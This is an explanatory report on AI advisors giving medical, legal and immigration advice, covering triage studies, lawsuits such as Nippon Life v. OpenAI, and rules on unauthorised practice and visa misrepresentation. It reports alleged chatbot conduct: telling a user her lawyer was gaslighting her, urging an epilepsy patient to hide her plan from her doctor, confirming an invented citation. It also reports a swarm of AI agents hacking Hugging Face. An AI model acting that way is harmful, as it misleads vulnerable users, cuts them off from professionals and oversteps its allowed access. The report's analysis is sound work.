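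In 33 of 64 responses to the clear emergencies (52%), the AI advisor told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which was not urgent enough. It also recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, although it told none of those patients to go to the emergency department.

The 33 misses behind the 52% figure involved only two illnesses, an asthma attack (28) and DKA (five). In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none of 128. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger depends on how an illness will develop.

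Test results improved ChatGPT Health's accuracy overall, from 55% to 78%, but they made its advice to the man with diabetes less safe. When it had only his symptoms, it sent him to the emergency department every time. When it also had his blood results, it told him to wait in 5 of 16 responses, and one explanation called his potassium and creatinine levels "reassuring".

Automatic escalation was unreliable too. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms. It appeared in none when the message also included normal lab results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

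Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% partly reflects the format of the test. ChatGPT Health had to pick a letter and couldn't ask the patient anything, which isn't how people use a chatbot. They ran the original cases through six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then rewrote the cases as a patient might put them and let the models answer either freely or with a single letter. Each model answered twice, giving 12 answers per case. The table shows how many of the 12 sent the patient to the emergency department at once. Two AI judges classified the free answers, and cells with two numbers show where they disagreed.

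| Emergency case | Original test format | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with blood results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The models under-triaged 17%, 50% or 21% of emergencies, depending on the format. But the free-text answers were better than their score. The judges counted a typical answer on diabetic ketoacidosis as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", although it told the patient to check his glucose and ketones now, to get seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them.

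Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but they didn't test ChatGPT Health, and their results rest on the same four cases. In every format, most answers failed on the asthma attack described only by its symptoms, although the physician who audited the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers also made urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report. A clear-headed patient with a glucose meter can do that, but diabetic ketoacidosis can cause confusion.

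Newer models still make some of these mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 answers to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### What people do with the answers

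In all of these tests, the AI received a tidy description of the illness. In practice, the patient has to supply the facts, understand the reply and act on it, and a mistake at any of these steps can keep the patient from getting or using a good answer.

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people could say what was wrong in a medical scenario and what they would do about it, in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain (Reuters, 2026). They assigned almost 1,300 volunteers to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other method they liked. Most people in the last group used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

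When given the scenarios directly, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Volunteers using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than volunteers without a chatbot.

The gap between the models alone and the people using them was larger for naming the illness than for judging how urgently to seek care. The models could name the illness, but most users didn't end up with the right answer. The models were not very good at judging urgency, and users did slightly worse. Some users left out important symptoms, and others failed to pick the right suggestion out of several wrong ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words and got opposite advice.

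Developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones, so the percentages may no longer hold. But more medical knowledge wouldn't solve the problem on its own, because the models in the trial usually had it already. It would help if the AI asked for missing facts before advising, as a doctor does.

Hua and colleagues tested for that habit in August 2026. They turned records of medical conversations into cases that reveal the patient's information in stages, and gave them to 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. At each stage, the right response was either to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or recommend urgent care. When the right response was to ask, the models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised that to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a routine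 appointment too early, which may end the conversation before the patient mentions an important symptom.

The same instruction made some models more cautious about emergencies. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 15.7% of urgent cases without the instruction and in 9.8% with it, while its rate of unnecessary referrals rose from 43% to 57%. These figures are approximate because GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified every model's answers, and a medical trainee rather than an experienced doctor settled the cases that needed clinical judgement. Hua and colleagues also capped the answers at about 225 words, which may have cut some off before the model asked its question.

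When separately asked what to do about feeling dizzy, ChatGPT-5.5 first advised sitting down and sipping water, then listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and asked its questions in the last sentence. Every part of that answer is defensible, but a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in it.

The results look better when a doctor will make the decision anyway. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, all at Google, 2026) included 802 American adults who used Gemini 2.5 Flash to prepare for an appointment. Some used a plain chatbot. The others used one instructed to ask about their situation, explain what to expect and build a list of questions for the doctor. Afterwards, 74% of those who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians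 who reviewed the conversations rated both versions highly for medical safety.

The study had no group without AI, and only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey. It also found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the patients', so a patient's confidence is poor evidence that the preparation was good. This matters less when the patient is about to see a doctor than when no doctor is available, because a doctor who hears a badly chosen question can ask a better one.

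### Lawsuits over medical advice from ChatGPT

Three people's cases have raised these questions in American courts. Journalists reported on all three between July and November 2026, soon after the complaints were filed, and no court had yet tested the allegations.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a near-fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The advice often came with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT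 isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

If a court accepted Winters's argument, the ruling would settle much of what the licensing statutes leave unclear in California. It would reach far beyond emergencies, and interpreting a named person's blood test could also become unlicensed practice. A narrower ruling might treat the advice as a product defect. Either way, Winters would probably have to show that he would have sought care sooner without ChatGPT, and OpenAI can answer that it told him in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT in place of a professional.

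David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He says he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

The parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle allege that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine. According to the Israeli news report *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor") (גואטה, 2026), their suit claims that the chatbot told her to keep the plan from her doctor and to continue with it even when she had seizures. OpenAI said that its newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. If the parents' account is accurate, their daughter had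 a doctor who knew her case, which many patients lack, and the AI advised her not to consult him.

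## Legal rights: legal information, legal advice and court filings

Adults may represent themselves in American courts, but the law restricts who may help them. A tenant can write her own reply to an eviction claim, but a neighbour without a law licence who writes it for her may be breaking the law, even if the reply is excellent. An AI advisor writes such replies for anyone who asks, and courts have only begun to consider whether the same law applies to it.

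### The rule against unauthorised practice of law

Every American jurisdiction reserves the practice of law for lawyers admitted there. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, explains that the rule against unauthorised practice exists to protect the public from incompetent advice and to preserve the integrity of the legal system. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a court paper signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. It saw the restriction as protecting the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", according to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Lawyers also worried about competition from corporations, which were doing legal work without them by the late 1800s. Illinois banned companies from offering legal work in 1917.

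Illinois courts define the practice of law broadly enough to include preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. If courts applied that definition to every remark about the law, few people could safely discuss it, so they let anyone give general legal information but let only lawyers advise on a particular person's case. Under this distinction, court clerks can explain what a form is for but generally can't tell anyone what to write on it.

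The legal rule treats drafts differently from the medical one. Preparing a draft for the consumer to sign may itself be work reserved for lawyers, so an AI company can't avoid the rule just by leaving the last step to the consumer.

### Software that made legal choices

Courts faced this problem long before chatbots. Frankfort Digital Services sold access to websites that prepared bankruptcy petitions. Goldman's *Bankruptcy Expert System is Practice of Law* reports that the company marketed its program as an expert system that "knows the law" and described rival products as little more than word processors. Customers answered questions about their debts and property. According to the ruling quoted in Blackman's *When does software engage in the unauthorized practice of law?* (2012), the program restated those answers and worked out where they belonged on the official forms. It also selected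 the exemptions, which determine what property a bankrupt person may keep.

In 2007, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled against Frankfort in *In re Reynoso*. It upheld findings that the company had acted as a bankruptcy petition preparer, a kind of business that federal law regulates, and had practised law without a licence. The fact that a program had done the work was no defence. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Can Software Be a Bankruptcy Petition Preparer* concluded that a preparer who goes beyond typing risks liability, whether a person or a program does the work.

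The ruling's reach is less certain. According to Prism Legal's *Court applies UPL to online legal service*, the ruling is easy to confine to its "bad" facts, including arguably false advertising and the lack of a lawyer behind the system, and might even protect a well-vetted system. A modern chatbot makes far more legal choices than Frankfort's program did. But OpenAI tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output as professional advice, whereas Frankfort advertised its program's legal expertise.

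Texas had already chosen a different approach. In 1999 a federal judge there held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts, amounted to the unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature changed the law within months, and an appeals court then lifted the ban on the program. Under the exemption, selling legal forms, books or software does not count as practising law if the product states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

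The exemption could cover a chatbot, since a chatbot is software, although a sentence buried in the terms of use might not be conspicuous enough. The exemption spares courts from deciding which choices a program made for its user. But it makes the seller's liability depend on a label, even though a label doesn't fix a badly drafted will.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre had long-term disability cover through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026 over her use of ChatGPT. According to the insurer's complaint, she worked for Nippon Express USA, which had bought the policy, though some news reports call her a former employee of the insurer.

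She filed a claim in July 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer approved the claim within days, then stopped paying in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled under the policy. She sued, then settled in January 2024. She received a payment and gave up all further claims over the policy. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", so she couldn't bring it again.

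A year later she told her lawyer she believed the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He disagreed and said the case was closed for good. She then allegedly uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that his letter had invalidated her feelings and dismissed her perspective. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

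ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court set aside a final order for certain reasons. The motion argued that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she learned some of the terms only later. The procedure was real, but another lawyer would probably have noticed that the part of the rule ChatGPT used for the first argument covers misconduct by an opposing party, not by her own lawyer.

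The judge refused to reopen the case on 13 February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She had sued two other companies the day before, and in March she added Nippon to that lawsuit.

In one filing in the new case, she cited a 2013 South Carolina decision called *Carr v. Gateway*. Nippon's lawyers found no such decision, but when they asked ChatGPT, it confirmed the citation and summarised the case. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a case with the same name in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have garbled a real citation. A litigant who searched only for the name could have found the Illinois case and thought her citation was sound.

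Court records support the settlement, the dismissal, the later filings and the judge's refusal. Nippon's account of what ChatGPT told her, and its claim that she dismissed her lawyers because of it, are so far only allegations. Nippon also alleges that ChatGPT drafted all her filings in the first case and helped with those in the second. Nippon bases this partly on the filings' style, including a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. She described ChatGPT to the court as a tool for litigants like her, but that doesn't prove who wrote any particular page.

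Reports give different totals for her filings because they count different things. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* counts 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices or statements, all filed in the first case after the motion to reopen. The National Law Review's "44+" is the number of motions and similar papers in the second case. Kalish's "over 60 filings" probably adds the motions from both cases. Nippon also counts 14 requests for judicial notice in the second case, which ask the judge to accept facts without proof, but one of them is already among the 44. That makes 57 papers in the second case and 30 in the first, or 87 in total, excluding the motion to reopen and the second case's original and amended complaints.

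Nippon makes three claims and seeks $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026.

| Claim | What Nippon has to show | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it | ChatGPT predicts text and can't have the required knowledge or intent |
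| Abuse of process | She used court procedures for an improper purpose, and OpenAI helped | ChatGPT can't knowingly help anyone, and her arguments were for the judge in her case to deal with |
| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI provided legal services in Illinois without a licence | ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise law |

Nippon based its third claim on the Illinois Attorney Act, under which "no person" may practise law without a licence. It did not use the 1917 Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which Kalish considers the obvious fit for a company accused of advising customers. This choice makes it easier for OpenAI to focus the case on whether ChatGPT is a person. The claim could still succeed, because the defendants are two corporations and Illinois's general rules for reading statutes allow "person" to include a corporation.

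In its reply, Nippon argued that OpenAI is responsible for its tool under product liability law and showed its intent through how it trained the model. Nippon also alleged that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. Monitoring software that scans millions of conversations is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about one woman's settlement.

Nippon later pointed to OpenAI's account of how a swarm of its AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, another company. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon thinks contradicts the company's portrayal of ChatGPT as a text predictor. But the agents' behavior in 2026 is weak evidence of what a chatbot intended when it answered Dela Torre in January 2025. The judge had not ruled on the motion to dismiss when Kalish wrote about the case on 9 October 2026.

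### Can a tool practise law?

OpenAI's best argument is that Dela Torre was the one practising law, and she was allowed to. It told the court that she "was entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool" to represent herself, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Litigants have long copied from form books, and nobody prosecutes the publishers. Federal rules also require people without a lawyer to sign every paper they file, and a judge can punish them for filing nonsense. Each filing therefore already had a person who had to sign it and answer for it.

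The comparison with form books is limited because ChatGPT can read a letter from the user's lawyer, pick a rule that might get around it and write up the facts to fit. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", while praising it as an aid to access to justice. Kalish accuses the company of wanting the benefits of two incompatible positions. The positions can be reconciled, because a law book is useful without understanding anything. But it is hard to see how a program could choose a federal rule and draft a motion under it without using legal knowledge in some sense.

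Nippon's best argument is that the law defines legal practice by the work, whoever or whatever does it. Illinois requires a licence to prepare court papers for other people, and OpenAI offers a product that prepares them. Pierga reaches a similar view from a 1980 Minnesota case. The court held that a lawyer-client relationship forms when someone receives legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. She writes that if ChatGPT had been a person, its conduct would probably have counted as unauthorised practice. *In re Reynoso* suggests that a company can't avoid that result by automating the work.

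If that argument succeeded, an AI could no longer safely help a tenant in Illinois answer an eviction claim, even if its answer was right and she couldn't afford a lawyer. The rule is also supposed to protect the person receiving the advice, but in this lawsuit Dela Torre's opponent is using it. The lawsuit does nothing for any complaint she may have about losing her lawyer.

Nippon's reading fits the Illinois definition better, but a court might hesitate to apply it to a chatbot because the result would be so broad. Even if Nippon wins on the licence, it could lose the contract claim, which depends on what OpenAI knew and intended.

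In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, technology lawyer Eran Kahana treats ChatGPT as a defective product. He argues that OpenAI should have built in refusals that users could not override for any answer that would amount to a legal conclusion about the user's situation. He accepts that no court has yet applied product liability to a generative AI system in this way.

His proposal focuses on how OpenAI built ChatGPT, which a court can examine without deciding whether software has intentions. It might not have prevented the harm in this case, though. Kahana thinks ChatGPT crossed the line when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong, but Nippon alleges that it criticised how the lawyer's letter treated her feelings. A filter for legal conclusions could easily let that criticism through while blocking a correct explanation of why her settlement was final.

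The answer about gaslighting was also the hardest to check. A judge read the motion to reopen and rejected it within weeks, although Nippon had to pay lawyers to oppose it. Nobody reviewed ChatGPT's opinion of the letter before she dismissed her lawyer, who could have told her that the motion would fail. An AI that drafts motions can leave the filing to its user, but it should be much more reluctant to tell her, based on a single letter, that her lawyer is manipulating her.

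Uploading a lawyer's letter carries a separate risk, because the other side may later be able to demand the conversation. On 10 February 2026, a New York judge held that a criminal defendant's documents from the consumer version of Claude weren't confidential legal communications. The same day, a Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman representing herself. Kahana reconciles the rulings by noting that the woman was in effect her own lawyer, while the defendant had used Claude without his lawyer's direction. Few people would know which rule applied to them before uploading.

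### AI-written filings and invented citations

Dela Torre's case is extreme, but many people now write court papers with AI. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Detection software makes mistakes, and it can't reliably show whether an AI invented an argument or tidied up the grammar. So the figure measures how common AI-assisted writing has become, but it doesn't measure the quality of the filings.

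People without lawyers brought half of all new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga. Many can't get a lawyer, so the alternative to an AI's draft may be a handwritten page or no filing.

Invented citations are the easiest AI errors to identify. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material an AI made up. By the end of 2025 it held more than 700 decisions from around the world, over half of them involving people without lawyers. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained only real cases. It also misses any invented citation that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

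Courts have responded unevenly:

- A Missouri appeals court fined a man $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that included invented cases.
- A federal court in Michigan fined another self-represented litigant $2,900.
- In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago suspected a man of citing invented cases but didn't punish him. It reminded people without lawyers that "accuracy and honesty matter".

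Lawyers make the same mistake, but they have a professional duty to review what the AI wrote. The American Bar Association set out that duty in 2024, in its first ethics guidance on AI. The guidance doesn't apply to people representing themselves, who are the least able to judge a draft and often the only ones to read it before filing.

Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, told Pierga that the legal system needs to make citation checking work on a larger scale. Software can do much of this without a human, by looking up every case in a draft and removing any that don't exist before the user sees it. It is harder to tell whether a real case supports the argument, and harder still to tell whether the argument is worth making.

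The federal court for northern New York has a "virtual assistant" that guides people through its procedures, and Alaska's courts worked with a legal technology company on a chatbot for people without lawyers. A court can't recommend arguments to one side, so these tools leave out much of what people want from ChatGPT, which is part of the reason they are safer.

### Claiming to be a lawyer

Regulators can use consumer protection law to act against an AI legal service without deciding whether software practises law. DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to generate legal documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check it.

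DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's final order, announced in February 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. The company may not claim that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence, but it may still produce legal documents if it advertises them honestly. Such an order can keep consumers from overestimating a service, but it doesn't provide anyone to review the documents.

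A bill proposed by New York legislators would have gone further by barring the "proprietor" of a chatbot from letting it give "substantive" advice, in law or other licensed professions, that would be unauthorised practice if a human gave it. The bill defined a proprietor as anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to someone else (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). OpenAI would therefore have been liable for ChatGPT but not for another firm's legal app built on its models.

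The bill would have let people sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. According to the law firm Dechert, the proprietor would have had to tell users they were talking to an AI, but this notice would not have protected it from liability. Under the Texas exemption, by contrast, a notice can protect against liability.

A New York State Bar Association committee backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), though lawyers, like doctors, have a financial interest in the subject. A Bloomberg Government column, *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), accepted that a chatbot with an invented bar number would be a problem, but objected that the bill covered far more than impersonation and left courts to guess where information ends and advice begins. The criticism is fair, because the main rule, as Yolin describes it,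 would also have applied to a chatbot that never claimed to be a lawyer, even though the bill's title referred to chatbots "impersonating" professionals.

The bill did not become law. Senators amended it on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists no vote by the full Senate. Bills that failed to pass both houses in 2026 expire and need new numbers in the next session, according to NYSAFP (2026), an association of New York family doctors.

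### Garfield, an AI law firm with a licence

England's default rule is more permissive. Anyone there may give most kinds of legal advice, though immigration advisers need authorisation. The law reserves a few activities for authorised people, including conducting a court case for someone else. A company needs permission for its AI to do that, and one company obtained it in 2025.

Garfield.Law helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, founded it with Daniel Long, a physicist. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, announced in May 2025 that it had authorised the company as the first law firm to provide its services through AI.

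Garfield's AI can write a reminder to the debtor, then a formal letter threatening a claim, then the court documents, and it can guide the client as far as the trial. It takes each step only with the client's approval. It may not suggest case law, because the regulator considers that high-risk for language models. This restriction prevents the case-law errors behind many of the fines in American courts, and it matters little in disputes over unpaid invoices, which seldom depend on precedent.

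Named solicitors are accountable to the regulator for the system's output and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. A client who loses money because of a bad filing can therefore claim against an insured law firm, whereas a ChatGPT user has to overcome OpenAI's disclaimers and its cap on damages.

Client approval works better here than it did for Dela Torre. A business owner knows whether she delivered the goods, what she charged and whether the customer paid, and most small debt claims depend on those facts. She can also decide whether recovering £800 is worth losing a customer, but Garfield's lawyers have to make sure the claim form meets the court's requirements.

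At launch, Young and Long checked every output themselves but planned to move to checking samples. Once they do, the client will be the only human to read most documents before the debtor or the court receives them. That may be acceptable for a standard claim over an unpaid invoice. If the debtor replies that the goods were faulty, the client will be approving arguments as well as facts, and a solicitor should read the next document before it is sent.

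## Visas and immigration: applications that are hard to correct

A visa applicant usually knows the facts of her case better than any lawyer does. But she signs a declaration that her answers are true, and a government can hold a false answer against her for years, sometimes for life.

The declaration an applicant signs covers answers that somebody else typed. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, tells applicants in *Consequences of immigration and citizenship fraud* that they are responsible for everything in the application, "even if a representative completes it for you". The British online form has a similar declaration, which also covers information from a helper or proxy. If an AI advisor ticks the wrong box and the applicant signs, the wrong answer counts as the applicant's own statement.

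Some mistakes in a visa application are easy to correct. According to the U.S. State Department's *Visa Denials*, an applicant whose file lacks a document has a year to supply it without paying for a new application. An applicant refused a visitor visa because the officer doubts she will go home can't appeal, but she can apply again with new evidence and a new fee. A false statement is harder to correct because it also counts against later applications.

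### Choosing the visa

An AI may give tailored advice before the applicant even starts the form, by choosing which form to use. Suppose a woman wants to spend six months in London with her partner and hopes to stay for good. The UK expects visitors to leave at the end of their visit. If the AI picks the visitor form because it is cheaper, she will probably be refused if she answers honestly, and she could be banned if she lies.

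The Immigration Advice Authority (IAA) regulates British immigration advisers who aren't lawyers. In *Immigration Assistance* (2025), it defines advice as an opinion on a course of action, or on "a range of options a person might take", based on what that person has told the adviser. By that definition, an AI that reads about the woman's circumstances and lists three suitable visas has advised her, even if it doesn't recommend one over the others.

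### What counts as misrepresentation

American law bars anyone who seeks a visa "by fraud or willfully misrepresenting a material fact". The State Department calls this a permanent ineligibility. Officers will refuse every later application on the same ground unless the Department of Homeland Security grants a waiver. For immigrants, a waiver generally requires extreme hardship to a spouse or parent who is a citizen or permanent resident.

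An applicant can break this rule without meaning to deceive anyone. *Matter of TEXPERTS, INC* (2026), a precedent decision by the Administrative Appeals Office of USCIS, the American immigration agency, explains that fraud requires an intent to deceive and an official who believed the statement and acted on it, but wilful misrepresentation requires neither. The applicant only has to know that the statement is false. An applicant who denies an old overstay because he thinks the question is a formality has wilfully misrepresented it, but one who has forgotten the overstay has not.

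The fact must also be material. Open Casebook's *State Department Foreign Affairs Manual on fraud/misrepresentation* reproduces the department's manual for its officers, which sets two alternative tests. A false answer is material if the applicant would be ineligible on the true facts, or if the answer cuts off a relevant line of inquiry that might well have led to a finding of inadmissibility. The department's web page for applicants gives only the first test, so an AI that relied on that page would understate the risk. Under the manual, silence is not in itself misrepresentation, but an applicant who ticks "no" has given an answer.

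An applicant who corrects a false statement must do so voluntarily and without delay. In the TEXPERTS case, a staffing company withdrew its petition after officials warned that they intended to find fraud, and the appeals office ruled that this came too late to count as a retraction. The office still set aside the fraud finding, because officials hadn't explained how the facts met the legal test.

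Under the United Kingdom's *Immigration Rules*, officials must refuse an applicant who used deception, and must generally refuse her later applications for the next ten years. They may refuse an application containing false information that the applicant did not know about, but this does not lead to a ten-year ban. *Part Suitability* (2025), the Home Office's guidance for its staff, requires them to show that deception was more likely than not, and that it was deliberate and dishonest.

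The guidance is more lenient than the second rule. Under the guidance, officials should not refuse an application on either ground if the applicant may have made an innocent mistake, such as stating an income of £40,000 when her documents show £4,000, though she may still fail to qualify on the lower income. Officials are less likely to believe an applicant who says she forgot two earlier visa refusals.

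Canada's rule is the strictest about honest mistakes. The Government of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2017) makes a person inadmissible for "directly or indirectly misrepresenting or withholding material facts" that could cause an error in applying the Act. The provision does not mention intent. The bar lasts five years from the final decision if the person is abroad, or from the enforcement of a removal order if she is in Canada. The separate criminal offence requires knowledge, according to IRCC's *Use of representatives*.

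Canadian courts allow a narrow exception for applicants who honestly and reasonably believed they were not misrepresenting anything and could not have known the truth. Sukhveer Kaur, a student from India, did not qualify. Her consultant had put a forged college acceptance letter in her application, and she signed without seeing the completed file. The tribunal accepted that she did not know the letter was false. But the Federal Court of Canada (2023) upheld the misrepresentation finding because she could have insisted on reading the application and called the college. Chief Justice Crampton acknowledged that the rule can be harsh, but saw no alternative while Canada had no practical way to hold foreign consultants accountable.

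The same reasoning would apply to an applicant who let an AI complete her form. The table shows the likely result if the AI enters a false answer about a material fact.

| What the applicant did | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer was false and signed | Permanent ineligibility, unless she gets a waiver | Refusal, then a ten-year ban | Five-year bar and possible prosecution |
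| Signed without reading the answer | Permanent ineligibility, unless she can show that she didn't know what the form said | Possible refusal, but no ban unless the Home Office proves deception | Five-year bar, as in Kaur's case |
| Read the answer but honestly misunderstood the question | No bar if the officer believes her | No refusal for the mistake itself, but she may not qualify | Five-year bar, unless the mistake was reasonable and she couldn't have known |

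In the United States, an applicant who signs an immigration form without reading an answer is still strongly presumed to know what the form says. The Board of Immigration Appeals set out this presumption in a 2018 ruling, *Matter of A.J. Valdez and Z. Valdez*.

An applicant may find it harder to blame an AI for a mistake than a human adviser. If she says that her representative made an innocent mistake, the Home Office generally expects evidence that she complained and a witness statement from the representative explaining the error. An AI can't give a witness statement, and its developer is unlikely to write one about a single chat. A saved transcript would help show what the AI told her, but it would also show whether she gave it the right facts.

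### Who may give immigration advice

All three countries restrict paid immigration advice, and their rules fit AI advisors differently.

In the United States, applicants may get advice from lawyers or from accredited representatives, who have Department of Justice approval to work for recognised non-profit organisations. Federal regulations also allow other people to help fill in the blanks on a printed form, if they do nothing more, charge no more than a nominal fee and don't claim expertise. An app resembles this kind of helper if it types in the applicant's own answers, but not if it charges several hundred dollars and works out what the answers should be.

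In the United Kingdom, a business that gives immigration advice without authorisation commits a crime, even if it charges nothing. To distinguish advice from practical help, the Immigration Advice Authority gives the example of library staff, who may help a man install the app he needs for his partner's application but may not tell him whether the couple's periods of living apart will be a problem. The law covers only advice given in the UK, so a firm in Dublin may advise a student in Belfast online without registering, but its representative would commit an offence by advising her in person in Belfast. A company that runs its AI from abroad could argue that it is in the same position as the Dublin firm.

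Canada restricts who may give immigration advice for payment. Lawyers, Quebec notaries, licensed consultants and, in some provinces, paralegals may do so. The *College of Immigration and Citizenship Consultants Act* (2019) also reserves titles such as "immigration consultant" for licensees. Because the restriction on advice depends on payment, it applies more clearly to a subscription visa app than to a free chatbot.

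Regulators have mostly addressed licensed advisers who use AI, and have said less about AI used without an adviser. The Canadian consultants' regulator told New Canadian Media (*AI is reshaping both sides of Canada’s immigration fraud battle*) that licensees must meet their professional obligations "regardless of the tools they may use". The Immigration Advice Authority's July *IAA Newsletter* (2026) mentions AI only in the title of a training video for advisers, "AI in the Tribunal". Mario Bellissimo, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that unauthorised practice "no longer necessarily involves an identifiable individual", which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for bad advice.

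*Use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published by Australia's regulator, OMARA, states that the country's ban on unlicensed immigration assistance has no exemption for information generated through AI, and that a person who provides assistance through AI may commit an offence. It doesn't specify whether that person would be the developer, the business that runs the app or someone else.

The British service FairGo avoids this problem by keeping its AI away from individual cases. Its bot answers routine questions and directs people to guides, while advisers handle complex cases, according to Legal Futures' *Community interest company uses AI to support immigration work*.

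### Declaring an old overstay

Suppose a man overstayed a 2018 visit to the UK by about three weeks and flew home at his own expense. He wants to visit again, and the application form asks whether he has ever stayed beyond his permission. He isn't sure of the dates, so he asks an AI whether he has to mention the overstay.

The AI can explain that the *Immigration Rules* disregard an overstay of 30 days or less that began on or after 6 April 2017, if the person left voluntarily and the government didn't pay for the departure. For earlier overstays, the limit is 90 days. His overstay would probably not count as a breach of immigration law.

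The 30-day rule governs how officials treat an overstay, but it does not allow applicants to leave one off the form. An AI could read that rule correctly and still wrongly advise him to answer "no". The deception rule covers false statements "whether or not relevant to the application", so a deliberate "no" could lead to a ten-year ban even though the overstay itself was harmless.

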